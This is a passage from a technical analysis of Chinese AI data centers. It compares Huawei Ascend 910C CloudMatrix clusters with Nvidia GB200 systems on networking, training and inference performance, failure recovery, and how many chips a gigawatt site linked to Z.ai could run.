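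| Peak BF16 throughput | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Units needed for 10,368 chips | 27 | 144 |
| Racks needed for 10,368 chips | 432 | 144 |

Outside the rack, operators connect NVL72s with Ethernet or InfiniBand, a specialized network that Nvidia sells. Either can carry 400 gigabits per second per chip, the same as Huawei's RoCE network. Nvidia's networking advantage is mainly inside the rack, where each chip has more than twice the bandwidth of a Huawei chip.

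Huawei's advantage is that it connects more chips with fast links. A group of 160 chips fits inside one CloudMatrix, but it would span three of Nvidia's NVL72 racks and send some of its expert traffic over the slower network between them. However, each Nvidia chip does more work and has more memory, so the operator might need fewer chips.

The two clusters are also less alike than the table suggests, because 10,368 Blackwell chips have 3.2 times the peak throughput of the same number of 910Cs. It would take 45 NVL72 racks, with 3,240 chips, to match the peak throughput of the 27 CloudMatrix units. A builder using the weaker chips has to connect about three times as many endpoints for the same throughput, which can change the design of the whole scale-out network.

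### When 10,368 chips need a third layer of switches

The standard scale-out network is a fat tree. Chips connect to leaf switches, and leaf switches connect to one another through a layer of spine switches. If every switch has k ports, a non-blocking tree uses half of each leaf's ports for chips and half for uplinks. Each spine uses one port per leaf, so the tree can have at most k leaves with k/2 chips each, or k²/2 chips in total. Adding a third layer raises the limit to k³/4.

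| Ports per switch | Limit with two layers | Limit with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 144 | 10,368 | 746,496 |
| 256 | 32,768 | 4,194,304 |

A cluster of 27 CloudMatrix units, each with 384 chips, has 10,368 chips in total, so it needs a third layer of switches if each switch has fewer than 144 ports. A switch with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second has 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second. With these switches, a builder could connect 21 CloudMatrix units (8,064 chips) in two layers, but adding a 22nd would require a third layer. The 3,240 Nvidia chips that match the 27-unit cluster's peak throughput would fit in two layers.

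Connecting 10,368 chips takes about 405 switches with 128 ports each in a three-layer tree, or about 122 switches with 256 ports each in a two-layer tree. The third layer also adds a cable for every chip, which requires 20,736 more optical modules, and data has to pass through more switches.

ByteDance used a three-layer tree for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, according to Lockwood. Alibaba's HPN network connects about 15,000 GPUs with two layers, where a conventional design would need three, according to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*. HPN is "dual-plane", meaning each GPU connects to two parallel trees. Splitting a 400-gigabit connection into two of 200 gigabits doubles the number of ports on each switch, which lets a two-layer tree connect four times as many chips.

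The 910C seems well suited to this because each of its two dies has its own 200-gigabit interface to the scale-out network. With 51.2-terabit switches, each plane could then connect 32,768 chips, more than three times the number in the example.

A builder could also accept a blocking network. If each 128-port leaf switch uses 96 ports for chips and only 32 for uplinks, two layers can connect 12,288 chips. When all the chips send to other leaves at once, each would get a third of its normal bandwidth. In the training example, the data-parallel traffic would then take up to 0.4 seconds instead of 0.14, which is tolerable in a step of nearly five seconds. This works only because the supernodes keep the expert traffic off the scale-out network.

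Another option is to wire the cluster around data parallelism. If all 27 supernodes hold identical copies of the model, chip number 1 in each supernode exchanges weight adjustments only with chip number 1 in the others. There are 384 such groups of 27 chips, and a 128-port switch can connect four groups, so 96 switches could in principle carry this traffic without a spine.

Engineers call each group a rail. A rail-optimized tree connects the chips in a rail to the same leaf but keeps the spine for other traffic. A network with only rails is cheaper but harder to use for anything else. Alibaba's engineers rejected a rail-only second layer for HPN because future models might not suit it, and mixture-of-experts models need communication between rails, according to notes by wuql20, in *[Paper Notes] Alibaba HPN*. The owner of a rented site would have another reason to avoid a rail-only design,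 since the next tenant may divide its models differently.

### ZCube, the design in Z.ai's filing

Z.ai credits a design called ZCube with improving the efficiency of its cluster networks (*Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*). *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (Chen, 2026) describes ZCube's use on a production cluster of about a thousand GPUs that served GLM-5.1 for coding. Chen works at HARNETS.AI and calls the deployment "ours", so Z.ai probably had outside help with it. Yan and colleagues introduced ZCube in an earlier paper on training.

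ZCube addresses a weakness of fat trees. A fat tree has many equally short routes between two leaves, and the network usually picks one for each data flow with a fixed formula that ignores congestion. The load evens out when there are thousands of small flows, but AI clusters have a few very large ones, and two of them can land on the same route while other routes stay empty. If eight flows choose at random among 128 routes, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least two collide.

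Inference with separate prefill and decode pools adds a more persistent problem. On the GLM-5.1 cluster, neighboring GPUs handled prefill and sent large KV caches to the decode GPUs. These transfers kept overloading the same few uplinks, and changing the formula didn't help.

ZCube removes the spine switches and leaves one normal route between any two GPUs. It divides the leaf switches into an odd group and an even group, and connects every odd switch directly to every even switch. Each GPU has two network ports, one for each group. Consecutive GPUs connect to the same even switch but to different odd switches, in rotation.

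Chen gives an example with 32 GPUs, four even switches and four odd switches. GPUs 1 to 8 share the first even switch, GPUs 9 to 16 share the second, and so on. The first odd switch connects GPUs 1, 5, 9 and every fourth one after that. Data from GPU 6 to GPU 27 leaves through the second odd switch and crosses to the fourth even switch, which delivers it. If GPUs 1 to 8 all handle prefill, two of them send through each odd switch, so their traffic spreads evenly without any switch having to measure congestion.

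A two-layer tree has two leaf switches for every spine switch, so removing the spine saves a third of the switches. Chen reports a 33% reduction in the cost of switches and optical modules. With the same GPUs and software, GPU throughput rose by 15%, and the 99th-percentile time to first token (the wait that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) fell by 40.6%.

This is good evidence that the old network was limiting that cluster's performance. But it comes from a single before-and-after comparison, and Chen gives only percentages. The old network was a rail-optimized tree that routed traffic by a fixed formula, so the test does not show that ZCube beats a tree that steers traffic around congestion.

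Chen's simulation is less convincing. When a quarter of the GPUs handled prefill, the busiest link carried 4.5 times the average load in the simulated tree and 1.33 times in ZCube. But the simulation connected neighboring GPUs to the same leaf. The real rail-optimized tree would have spread each server's GPUs over several leaves, so the simulation probably exaggerates the gap. With eight large flows between random GPUs, the two networks did equally badly.

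ZCube has only one route between each pair of GPUs, which makes failures harder to handle. A fat tree switches to another route within microseconds, while ZCube needs a central controller to set up a detour, which takes milliseconds. In a network with 128 switches in each group, a broken link between two switches would affect only 0.006% of GPU pairs. A pause of milliseconds should not slow training or inference much, but the whole cluster depends on that controller.

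If each switch had 256 ports at 200 gigabits, ZCube would need about 102 switches in each group for the 10,368-chip example, or about 204 in total, half as many as the three-layer tree. Machine Heart's *How ZCube Redefines 20‑Year‑Old Networking Logic to Boost GPU Throughput by 15%* puts ZCube's limit at 16,384 GPUs with 400-gigabit connections, and at 65,536 with newer switches and Nvidia's four-port ConnectX-8 network cards. A site that excluded all Nvidia equipment would need similar cards from another supplier.

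Chen does not say who made the cluster's GPUs, which may be Chinese. We therefore can't infer from the measured gains how ZCube performs with Chinese chips, though its wiring doesn't depend on the manufacturer. The 910C's two scale-out interfaces would fit a design that needs two ports per chip.

Other companies are also moving away from fat trees. Amazon's default network for most of its cloud workloads is now a flatter design that connects routers in a mesh based on random graphs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon unveils Resilient Network Graphs data center network*. This design keeps many routes between machines and relies on better routing software to choose among them.

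### Why a company would keep several clusters

Bloomberg's source said Z.ai has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips. There are practical reasons to stop at about this size, even when all the chips are the same, although one large cluster could do everything the smaller ones do and also train bigger models.

According to wuql20, Alibaba planned HPN around buildings with 18 megawatts of power, each big enough for one network of about 15,000 GPUs. Keeping every cable inside the building also let Alibaba use short-range optical modules, which cut the cost of the modules by 70%. A gigawatt site would probably have many buildings or halls, and the simplest plan is to give each one its own cluster.

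A smaller cluster may also avoid a third layer of switches, and it has fewer parts that can interrupt a job. *UB-Mesh* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 nodes has roughly a million optical modules. If each module fails on average once in 100 years, a million modules produce 27 failures a day. The 27 CloudMatrix units in the example have about 187,000 modules, so they would have five failures a day at the same rate. Many failures only slow a job down, but some will force a training run to restart from its last saved state.

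Chips also arrive over months, and a developer can start using the first 10,000 while the next hall is still empty. Separate clusters let it train models in one place and serve customers from another, or repair and upgrade one cluster without stopping the rest. Z.ai's accounts suggest that it rents most of its computing, so its clusters may come from different owners. Language may also partly explain the number, since Chinese has a single word for 10,000 and "ten-thousand-card cluster" is a standard industry label.

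The main drawback of separate clusters is that the largest models take longer to train. The hypothetical run that took 35 days on 10,000 chips would take about nine days on 40,000, if the larger cluster were equally efficient. A company with four clusters of 10,000 chips could train four models at once in those 35 days, but it couldn't finish any of them sooner.

Separate clusters also waste capacity when jobs don't fit neatly. Suppose each job needs 6,000 chips. Four clusters of 10,000 can run four jobs and leave 16,000 chips idle, while a single cluster of 40,000 can run six and leave 4,000 idle. Huawei found a smaller effect of this kind when it simulated supernodes of different sizes using records of real jobs. With jobs in blocks of about ten chips, supernodes with 384 chips had over 94% of their chips allocated, compared with less than 91% for supernodes with 224.

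A developer benefits more from having all its chips on one network if its software places each job carefully. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* describes a scheduler that assigns the parts of a job that exchange the most data to chips close together in the network. The scheduler sped up a production training run on more than 9,600 GPUs by 10.6%.

A company can also join separate clusters for a single run if the connection between them is fast enough. Each cluster would train its own copy of the model and combine its weight adjustments internally before sending a single set to the other. For the 700-billion-weight model, that is 1.4 terabytes in each direction per step. A 10-terabit-per-second link would carry this in 1.1 seconds, about a quarter of the time the arithmetic takes, and part of the transfer could overlap with the arithmetic if the chips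 start the exchange before they finish calculating. Two halls on the same site could have such a link at moderate cost. Clusters in different cities would need far more expensive connections, or a training method that exchanges adjustments less often.

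## How Chinese clusters have performed in real training and inference

Huawei trained a large language model on a single cluster of 8,192 Ascend chips, according to *Pangu Ultra* (April 2025). The state-owned carrier China Telecom has since trained one on 8,192 of the newer 910C chips, according to its report *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). Chinese clusters nearly as large as the ones Bloomberg's source attributed to Z.ai can therefore run a single job. How much work they complete depends on the kind of model and the software.

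Almost all the detailed measurements are of Ascend chips, and most come from Huawei or its partners. None comes from Z.ai's site, and they are a poor guide to how a site filled with chips from Cambricon or Moore Threads would perform.

### Training speed

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the chips spend most of their time on large, regular multiplications. Huawei reported an MFU of over 52% for Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion weights. The chips were probably 910Bs, judging by their memory and network speed, which match those of the 910B servers in *MixServe* (2026), a paper on serving models.

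Mixture-of-experts models like Z.ai's are harder to train efficiently because their multiplications are smaller and the chips exchange more data. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 30% for a model of this kind with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 chips. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.1% for one with 505 billion weights on 384 910Cs, the number in one CloudMatrix.

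The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute did better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. Its report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), gives an MFU of 34.2% for post-training the model on 910Cs. This is probably the project covered in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), which put the cluster at 1,000 chips.

In a similar job, Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, at 368 TFLOPS per H100 and 1,048 per GB200, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). These figures are somewhat high because Nvidia forced tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which real training doesn't quite achieve.

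In the table, B and T stand for billions and trillions of weights. The useful rates for Huawei's chips are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Chips | MFU | Useful TFLOPS per chip | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135B, dense | 8,192 910Bs (probably) | over 52% | about 210 | Huawei |
| 7B, dense | 64 910Cs | 48.0% | 339 | Huawei and Zhejiang University |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718B | about 6,000 910Bs | 30.0% | 56–120 | Huawei |
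| 505B, mixture-of-experts | 384 910Cs | 19.1% | 135 | Huawei and Zhejiang University |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6T, post-training | 1,000 910Cs (probably) | 34.2% | about 240 | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 1,024 H100s | 19% of FP8 peak | 368 | Nvidia |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | GB200s | 21% of FP8 peak | 1,048 | Nvidia |

The 910B and 910C don't support FP8, so the Ascend runs must have used arithmetic of 16 bits or more. The H100 run used FP8, which doubles the peak that its MFU is measured against. The run's MFU would be 37% against the H100's BF16 peak.

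A chip can therefore have a higher MFU than another and still do less work. The 910Cs that trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a higher MFU than Nvidia's GB200s, but each GB200 did more than four times as much useful arithmetic. Compared with the 910Cs in the two large runs, each GB200 did four to eight times as much, and each H100 did 1.5 to 2.7 times as much. These ranges are rough because the models differ.

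Authors also calculate MFU differently. At 30% of a 400-TFLOPS peak, each chip in the Pangu Ultra MoE run would have done 120 TFLOPS of useful work. But the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, and each token uses 39 billion weights. At six operations per weight, that is about 56 TFLOPS per chip, or 14% of the peak. The six-operations rule leaves out part of the arithmetic in attention, and Huawei may have assumed a lower peak. Together these could explain most of the difference.

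Communication took up a large part of the time in both 910C runs on mixture-of-experts models. Sun and colleagues found that the chips spent 65% of each step computing and 31% waiting for data from other chips. Sending tokens to experts and back took 19.5% of the step. The previous section's calculation for a hypothetical model implied about 8%, but it assumed every link ran at full speed.

In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, communication took about half of the chips' working time before the team improved the software. Expert traffic made up only 15% of that communication time, and most of the rest came from tensor, data and pipeline parallelism. The supernode had made expert traffic fast, but the model was so large that the team also had to split its layers and individual multiplications across many chips.

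### Training time for a model of GLM-5's size

The MFU formula can be rearranged to give the length of a run:

t = 6 × N × D ÷ (n × P × MFU)

GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training such a model takes about 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.84 × 10²⁴ operations.

Ten thousand 910Cs have a combined peak of 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At an MFU of 30%, they would do 2.34 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and finish in 34 days. At 20%, they would take 51 days.

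The next table uses the measured rates instead of an assumed MFU.

| 10,000 chips | Useful TFLOPS per chip | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 910C, at the rate of the 505B run | 135 | 59 days |
| 910C, at the rate of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run | 240 | 33 days |
| H100 | 368 | 22 days |
| GB200 | 1,048 | 8 days |

These times assume that nothing breaks and that the rates hold at 10,000 chips. The 505-billion-weight run used only 384 chips, and larger clusters usually lose some efficiency.

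Even a two-month training run is practical, so one cluster of 10,000 910Cs is enough to train a model of GLM-5's size. But developers also run many experiments before the final run. If those experiments take four to eight times as long, a company can try fewer ideas unless it has more chips.

### Why long runs on 10,000 chips stop

Because the chips in a conventional training run move from step to step together, one broken chip or cable can stop the whole job. If failures are independent, the average time between interruptions is

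M = m ÷ n

where n is the number of chips and m is the average time that one chip, with its share of the cables and other equipment, runs without causing an interruption.

For comparison, Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes a cluster of 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. That implies an m of about 50,700 hours, so each chip would stop the job once in nearly six years on average. At the same rate, a job would run between interruptions for about two days on 1,000 chips, five hours on 10,000, and half an hour on 100,000.

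The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume training without starting over. A common training method keeps three four-byte numbers for each weight: a precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide its updates. With this method, a checkpoint of a model the size of GLM-5 would take up about 9 terabytes.

Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If a checkpoint takes C minutes to save, the cluster saves one every T minutes, and a restart takes R minutes, then

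share of time lost ≈ C ÷ T + T ÷ 2M + R ÷ M

The middle term accounts for the work lost to failures, which averages half an interval per failure. The best interval is about √(2 × C × M).

Suppose a 10,000-chip cluster has chips that fail at Meta's rate, and it takes one minute to save a checkpoint and 15 minutes to restart. The cluster should save about every 25 minutes, and it would lose 13% of its time. If the hardware fails three times as often, the loss rises to 29%, even with the best checkpoint interval for that rate. The slower 59-day run would then take about 82 days instead of 68. Cutting the restart to five minutes would reduce the loss to 19%, so faster recovery can offset much of the effect of less reliable hardware. *Leto* (2026) describes one approach, which is to recover on the hardware that survived the failure.

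MFU figures often leave out these losses because engineers measure MFU while the cluster is healthy. Sun and colleagues' 19.1% comes from 21 consecutive steps, which took less than three minutes. *SLAI T-Rex* includes a longer test that ran 800 steps on a smaller DeepSeek model without numerical errors, but it used only 128 dies (64 packaged chips).

The Pangu Ultra run is better evidence of endurance. Training on 13.2 trillion tokens at an MFU of 52% would have taken 10 to 12 weeks of pure computing on 8,192 910B chips. At Meta's failure rate, a run of that length would stop about 300 times, so Huawei must have had a workable way to recover. Huawei also reported no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error that can ruin a run. It credited this to changes in the model's design, but frequent undetected arithmetic errors in the chips would probably still have caused some spikes.

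Failure statistics like Meta's are scarce for Ascend clusters, so it is hard to tell whether Huawei's chips are as reliable as Nvidia's or whether its engineers had to restart the job much more often.

### The software work behind the results

The published speeds are the result of a lot of engineering. In each of these cases, the team started with software that already worked:

| Run | MFU before | MFU after |
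|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 43% | over 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| 7B dense model | 35.7% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.7% | 34.2% |

The DeepSeek-V4-Pro run is the best guide to how hard it is to move an existing model to Ascend, because another company had designed the model. With the open-source recipe, the chips did only a third as much useful work as they did later.

*SLAI T-Rex* reports that a single training step involved about 206,500 operator launches on the chips profiled. More than half of the operators finished within 20 microseconds and together did only 2% of the work, but each took a fixed amount of time to start, and many had to move data in and out of memory. The slowest operator, which calculates weight adjustments for sparse attention, took 17% of the computing time. While it ran, the chip's arithmetic units were mostly idle as the chip fetched scattered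 pieces of data.

The team merged groups of small operators so that the chip could keep intermediate results in its internal memory. In one case, 896 merged operators replaced 5,376 small ones and ran nearly nine times as fast. The team also built an AI agent that rewrites an operator, tests it on the chip and tries again. The agent doubled the speed of 14 operators on average. This fits Z.ai's claim that its own AI agent has halved the time its engineers need for such work.

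A recurring problem on Ascend is that the server's CPUs send instructions too slowly. Z.ai and Huawei ran into it when they trained GLM-Image. In the Pangu Ultra MoE run, fixing it raised the MFU by about 16%, as much as any other group of changes. China Telecom reserved CPU cores for sending instructions so that other tasks would not interrupt them.

Communication software also affects how fast data moves between dies. In a test with 16 dies, Sun and colleagues moved data at 125 GB/s, while the standard PyTorch software reached 57 GB/s on the same hardware. PyTorch had packed the data into blocks that moved inefficiently over the links.

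Some developers also design their models to suit the chip. Huawei compared about 10,000 designs in simulation before choosing one for Pangu Ultra MoE. China Telecom chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones because the 910C is good at large multiplications but weaker at the small steps between them. This made training about 10% faster. Z.ai could do the same with a future GLM model, but a design that suits Ascend may run less well on other makers' chips.

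Getting a finished model to run takes much less work than training one. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reported that more than 10 chipmakers had adapted a new model from the Chinese developer SenseTime by its release day in November. However, that model has only 9 billion weights, and a model that runs on a chip doesn't necessarily run fast.

### Failed and successful attempts to train on Chinese chips

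The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Ascend for its next model, but that it ran into persistent technical problems, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It reportedly returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it is plausible given how much work the successful runs took. DeepSeek's engineers are among the best in China at getting performance out of hardware, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the problems.

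China Telecom moved in the other direction. It trained an early model on 640 Nvidia A100s and the next generation on a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascend chips, according to its *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). By December 2025 it had scaled its training to models with about a trillion weights, according to the *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025). The model it trained on 8,192 910Cs in 2026 has 285 billion weights and uses 17 billion for each token. Those chips have about twice the combined peak performance of the ones that trained Pangu Ultra.

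This is stronger evidence than Huawei's own runs, because a customer did the work and kept using the chips for several generations. But China Telecom is state-owned and has invested in Huawei's software for years. A private company under pressure to release its next model quickly might not accept the same delays.

Among private companies, the delivery company Meituan built a model with 1.6 trillion weights without Nvidia hardware, according to *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In June, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) listed five models trained on Chinese chips and found that more laboratories were experimenting with the chips for the earlier phases of training. Many earlier claims covered only the later phases, which need less computing. Baidu's run on 5,000 Kunlun chips, for example, was continued pre-training, according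 to Hugging Face.

Other observers were less impressed that summer. Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training. Practitioners at the July conference in Shanghai told Asia Society's contributor that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. The contributor concluded that Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips, through partners abroad.

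These accounts are compatible. Training a large model on Ascend is possible, but a developer that can rent Blackwell chips abroad will usually finish sooner and with less engineering. Z.ai may find it harder than its competitors to rent those chips because it is on the Entity List, so it has more reason to accept the extra work of using Ascend.

The published record probably makes training on Chinese chips look easier than it is, because companies announce their successes, while failed runs usually become public only if someone leaks them. We don't know how many developers tried Ascend or another Chinese chip and gave up.

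### Inference speed

The most detailed published serving test appears in Huawei's 2025 paper on CloudMatrix 384. The test used DeepSeek-R1 with weights in 8-bit integers. Each 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second in the prefill stage, assuming an even load on the experts, and generated 1,943 tokens a second in the decode stage.

For the decode test, Huawei allowed each user to wait up to 50 milliseconds per token, or about 20 tokens a second. When it tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, or 67 tokens a second, output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip, because a chip has to serve fewer users at once to answer each one faster. An operator can therefore report more than three times as much output per chip by choosing the looser limit.

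The same paper lists about 1,850 generated tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek's own service on Nvidia H800s. A 910C thus seems roughly level with an H800 at this task, although Huawei's figure comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's is an average from a live service. This is a much better result than Huawei's chips achieve in training. But the H800 belongs to the same generation as the H100, so the 910C would compare less favorably with current Nvidia chips.

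Long conversations are still difficult to process. In *ASAP* (2026), engineers ran the prefill stage of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 32 Ascend dies in a CloudMatrix and had to limit sequences to about 8,000 tokens per device because the KV cache needs so much memory. Coding assistants often send prompts many times longer, so an operator has to split each one across several devices.

China Telecom studied the same problem with a technique called IndexShare, which it credits partly to Z.ai. IndexShare lets several layers of a model with sparse attention reuse one selection of earlier tokens. In Huawei's simulation software, combining sparse attention with IndexShare made prefill 4.7 times as fast for conversations of 256,000 tokens on 910Cs, but decoding only 1.27 times as fast. China Telecom warned that real systems may do worse. The small gain in decoding is plausible, since neither method reduces how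 many weights the chips must read.

Newer claims about inference are bigger but less detailed. *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (Zhang, 2026) reports that iFlytek has put a model with 293 billion weights on a domestic inference cluster of 10,000 chips. The article doesn't give the model's speed, and the chips could be working in many small groups.

*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reported in December that the Chinese developer MiniMax had made its M4 model 55 times as efficient in two months, largely by redesigning the model and storing some data on solid-state drives. Like Z.ai's threefold gain, this improvement is relative to the company's own starting point. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, still gave M4 50 points out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it.

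## How much computing a gigawatt of Chinese chips provides

A 1-gigawatt data center could run roughly half a million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Their combined peak would be about 450 exaflops in BF16 (one exaflops is 1,000 petaflops), and the same site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems would have about 2.3 times as much. The estimate takes three steps:

IT power = site power ÷ PUE

supernodes = IT power ÷ power per supernode

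peak throughput = supernodes × chips per supernode × peak per chip

The 910C is the natural chip to base an estimate on because Huawei was already selling it in volume before July 2026 and outsiders have studied it most closely. Z.ai's data center may use different chips.

### Power per supernode

Tom's Hardware put the power draw of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 at about 559 kilowatts, including networking and storage, and that of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 at 145. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* used 599.8 kilowatts for the CloudMatrix and the same 145 for the Nvidia rack. Both sets of figures probably come from a model by SemiAnalysis, which wrote that the CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack. That ratio fits ChinaTalk's figures better than Tom's Hardware's. All of these are outside estimates, and nobody has published a measurement.

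Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, imply about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, or 580 kilowatts for a group of 384. This is only a partial check, because Epoch probably assumed the 1.5 kilowatts. *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's IT power at 170 megawatts, and *AI data centers updates* lists 104,700 910Cs and 7,700 older 910Bs there. Epoch inferred the power from rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images, then worked out how many chips that power could supply.

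SemiAnalysis gives 132 kilowatts for a version of Nvidia's GB200 system that spreads its 72 chips over two racks. Epoch's figures for Colossus 2, a very large data center in Tennessee that uses Nvidia chips, imply about 153 kilowatts for every 72 chips. The figure of 145 kilowatts falls between these two and looks reasonable.

If the CloudMatrix draws 560 kilowatts and the NVL72 draws 145, the NVL72 has 2.3 times the peak computing power per watt, at 1.24 TFLOPS against 0.54. The other power estimates put this ratio between 2.2 and 2.7. The gap is smaller for work limited by memory. SemiAnalysis found that the CloudMatrix uses 1.9 times as much power as the NVL72 per unit of memory bandwidth, and only 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity. A gigawatt of 910Cs would therefore compare better with Nvidia at generating answers than at training.

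### From a gigawatt to half a million chips

If the reported gigawatt is total power rather than IT power, the number of chips also depends on the PUE. ChinaTalk assumed 1.11, close to what the big American cloud companies report. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses a peak-load PUE of about 1.2 for those companies and 1.4 for other operators.

| Meaning of "1 gigawatt" | IT power | CloudMatrix systems | 910C chips | Peak BF16 |
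|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total power, PUE 1.4 | 714 MW | 1,190–1,276 | 457,000–490,000 | 357–383 exaflops |
| Total power, PUE 1.2 | 833 MW | 1,389–1,488 | 533,000–571,000 | 417–446 exaflops |
| Total power, PUE 1.11 | 901 MW | 1,502–1,609 | 577,000–618,000 | 450–483 exaflops |
| IT power | 1,000 MW | 1,667–1,786 | 640,000–686,000 | 500–536 exaflops |

The lower number in each range assumes 600 kilowatts per system, and the higher number assumes 560. The calculations below use 833 megawatts of IT power and 560 kilowatts per system, which gives 571,000 chips, the middle of the whole range.

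That is probably a little generous, because some IT power goes to ordinary servers, storage and the network between supernodes. In its estimate for a 400-megawatt site, ChinaTalk set aside 48 of 360 megawatts for standard processors and storage. Subtracting the same share here would leave about 495,000 chips. TechNode (2026) also called the site "1GW-class", which could be rounded up from a smaller figure.

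### Newer systems

Huawei's next generation of chips may not raise these totals. Epoch expects a new building at Horinger to add about 75,600 Ascend 950DTs and 135 megawatts, or 1.79 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 833 megawatts would run about 467,000 of them. If they were the version Huawei puts in its 64-chip cabinet, their combined peak would be 227 exaflops in BF16, half as much as with 910Cs. In FP8, which the 910C doesn't support, the peak would be 429 exaflops. Total memory bandwidth would be almost the same as with 910Cs.

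The 1.79-kilowatt figure is probably also Epoch's assumption, and the building won't open until 2028, so the real chip may do better. But Huawei's main gain from the 950 seems to be the higher yield of its smaller dies.

Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation has 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. If that held for 16-bit training, Nvidia's lead over the 910C would grow from 2.3 times to about 12 times. Vendors usually make such claims for low-precision inference, so the training lead is probably smaller than that.

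### Three scales of comparison with Nvidia

The size of Nvidia's lead depends on whether the chips are compared one for one or at equal power. The table uses an MFU of 20% to 35% for the 910C, roughly the range that Chinese teams have reported for mixture-of-experts models. For the GB200, it uses the 1,048 TFLOPS per chip that Nvidia measured with DeepSeek-V3, which is 42% of the BF16 peak.

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia GB200 | Nvidia's lead |
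|---|---|---|---|
| **One chip** | | | |
| Power, with its share of the system | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW | |
| Peak | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 3.2 times |
| **A cluster of 10,368 chips** | | | |
| IT power | 15 MW | 21 MW | |
| Peak | 8.1 exaflops | 25.9 exaflops | 3.2 times |
| Useful | 1.6–2.8 exaflops | 10.9 exaflops | 3.8–6.7 times |
| **A full site with 833 MW of IT power** | | | |
| Chips | 571,000 | 414,000 | |
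| Peak | 446 exaflops | 1,034 exaflops | 2.3 times |
| Useful | 89–156 exaflops | 434 exaflops | 2.8–4.9 times |

Nvidia's lead is smaller for a full site than for a single chip because each Nvidia chip uses more power, so fewer can run on a gigawatt. The lead widens again when measured by useful throughput, partly because Nvidia's run used FP8 and an artificially even load on the experts.

Even at the low end, a full site of 910Cs would perform more useful operations in one day than the 6.84 × 10²⁴ needed to train a model of GLM-5's size. No developer would run half a million chips as one job, but the site could be split into 55 clusters, each able to train such a model in four to seven weeks.

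ChinaTalk estimated a narrower gap, with 248,000 petaflops of usable throughput for a 400-megawatt American site and 128,000 for a Chinese one. Instead of using MFU, it multiplied memory bandwidth by 200 operations per byte, an assumed average for large training runs. This favors the CloudMatrix, which has high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic throughput. The method implies that a CloudMatrix reaches 82% of its peak throughput, far above anything Huawei or its customers have reported in training. ChinaTalk also left out network delays, which took up a large part of the time in the published 910C runs.

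### A few clusters would barely use the site

Bloomberg's source described several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. One cluster of 10,368 910Cs needs about 15 megawatts, or 1.8% of the site's IT power. Five would need 76 megawatts, about 9%. Filling the site would take 55, far more than "several" suggests.

Z.ai's inference cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips would use more of the site's power. At the same power per chip, 100,000 chips would need about 146 megawatts, or 17.5% of the site. If the site housed all of these chips and five training clusters, almost three-quarters of its power would still be unused.

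A different make of chip would make little difference. For five clusters of 10,000 chips to use 833 megawatts, each chip and its share of the equipment would have to draw nearly 17 kilowatts, more than eight times as much as a GB200. So the source's two claims can both be true only if the site was mostly empty or held many more chips than the remark about clusters suggests.

### Could Chinese chipmakers fill it?

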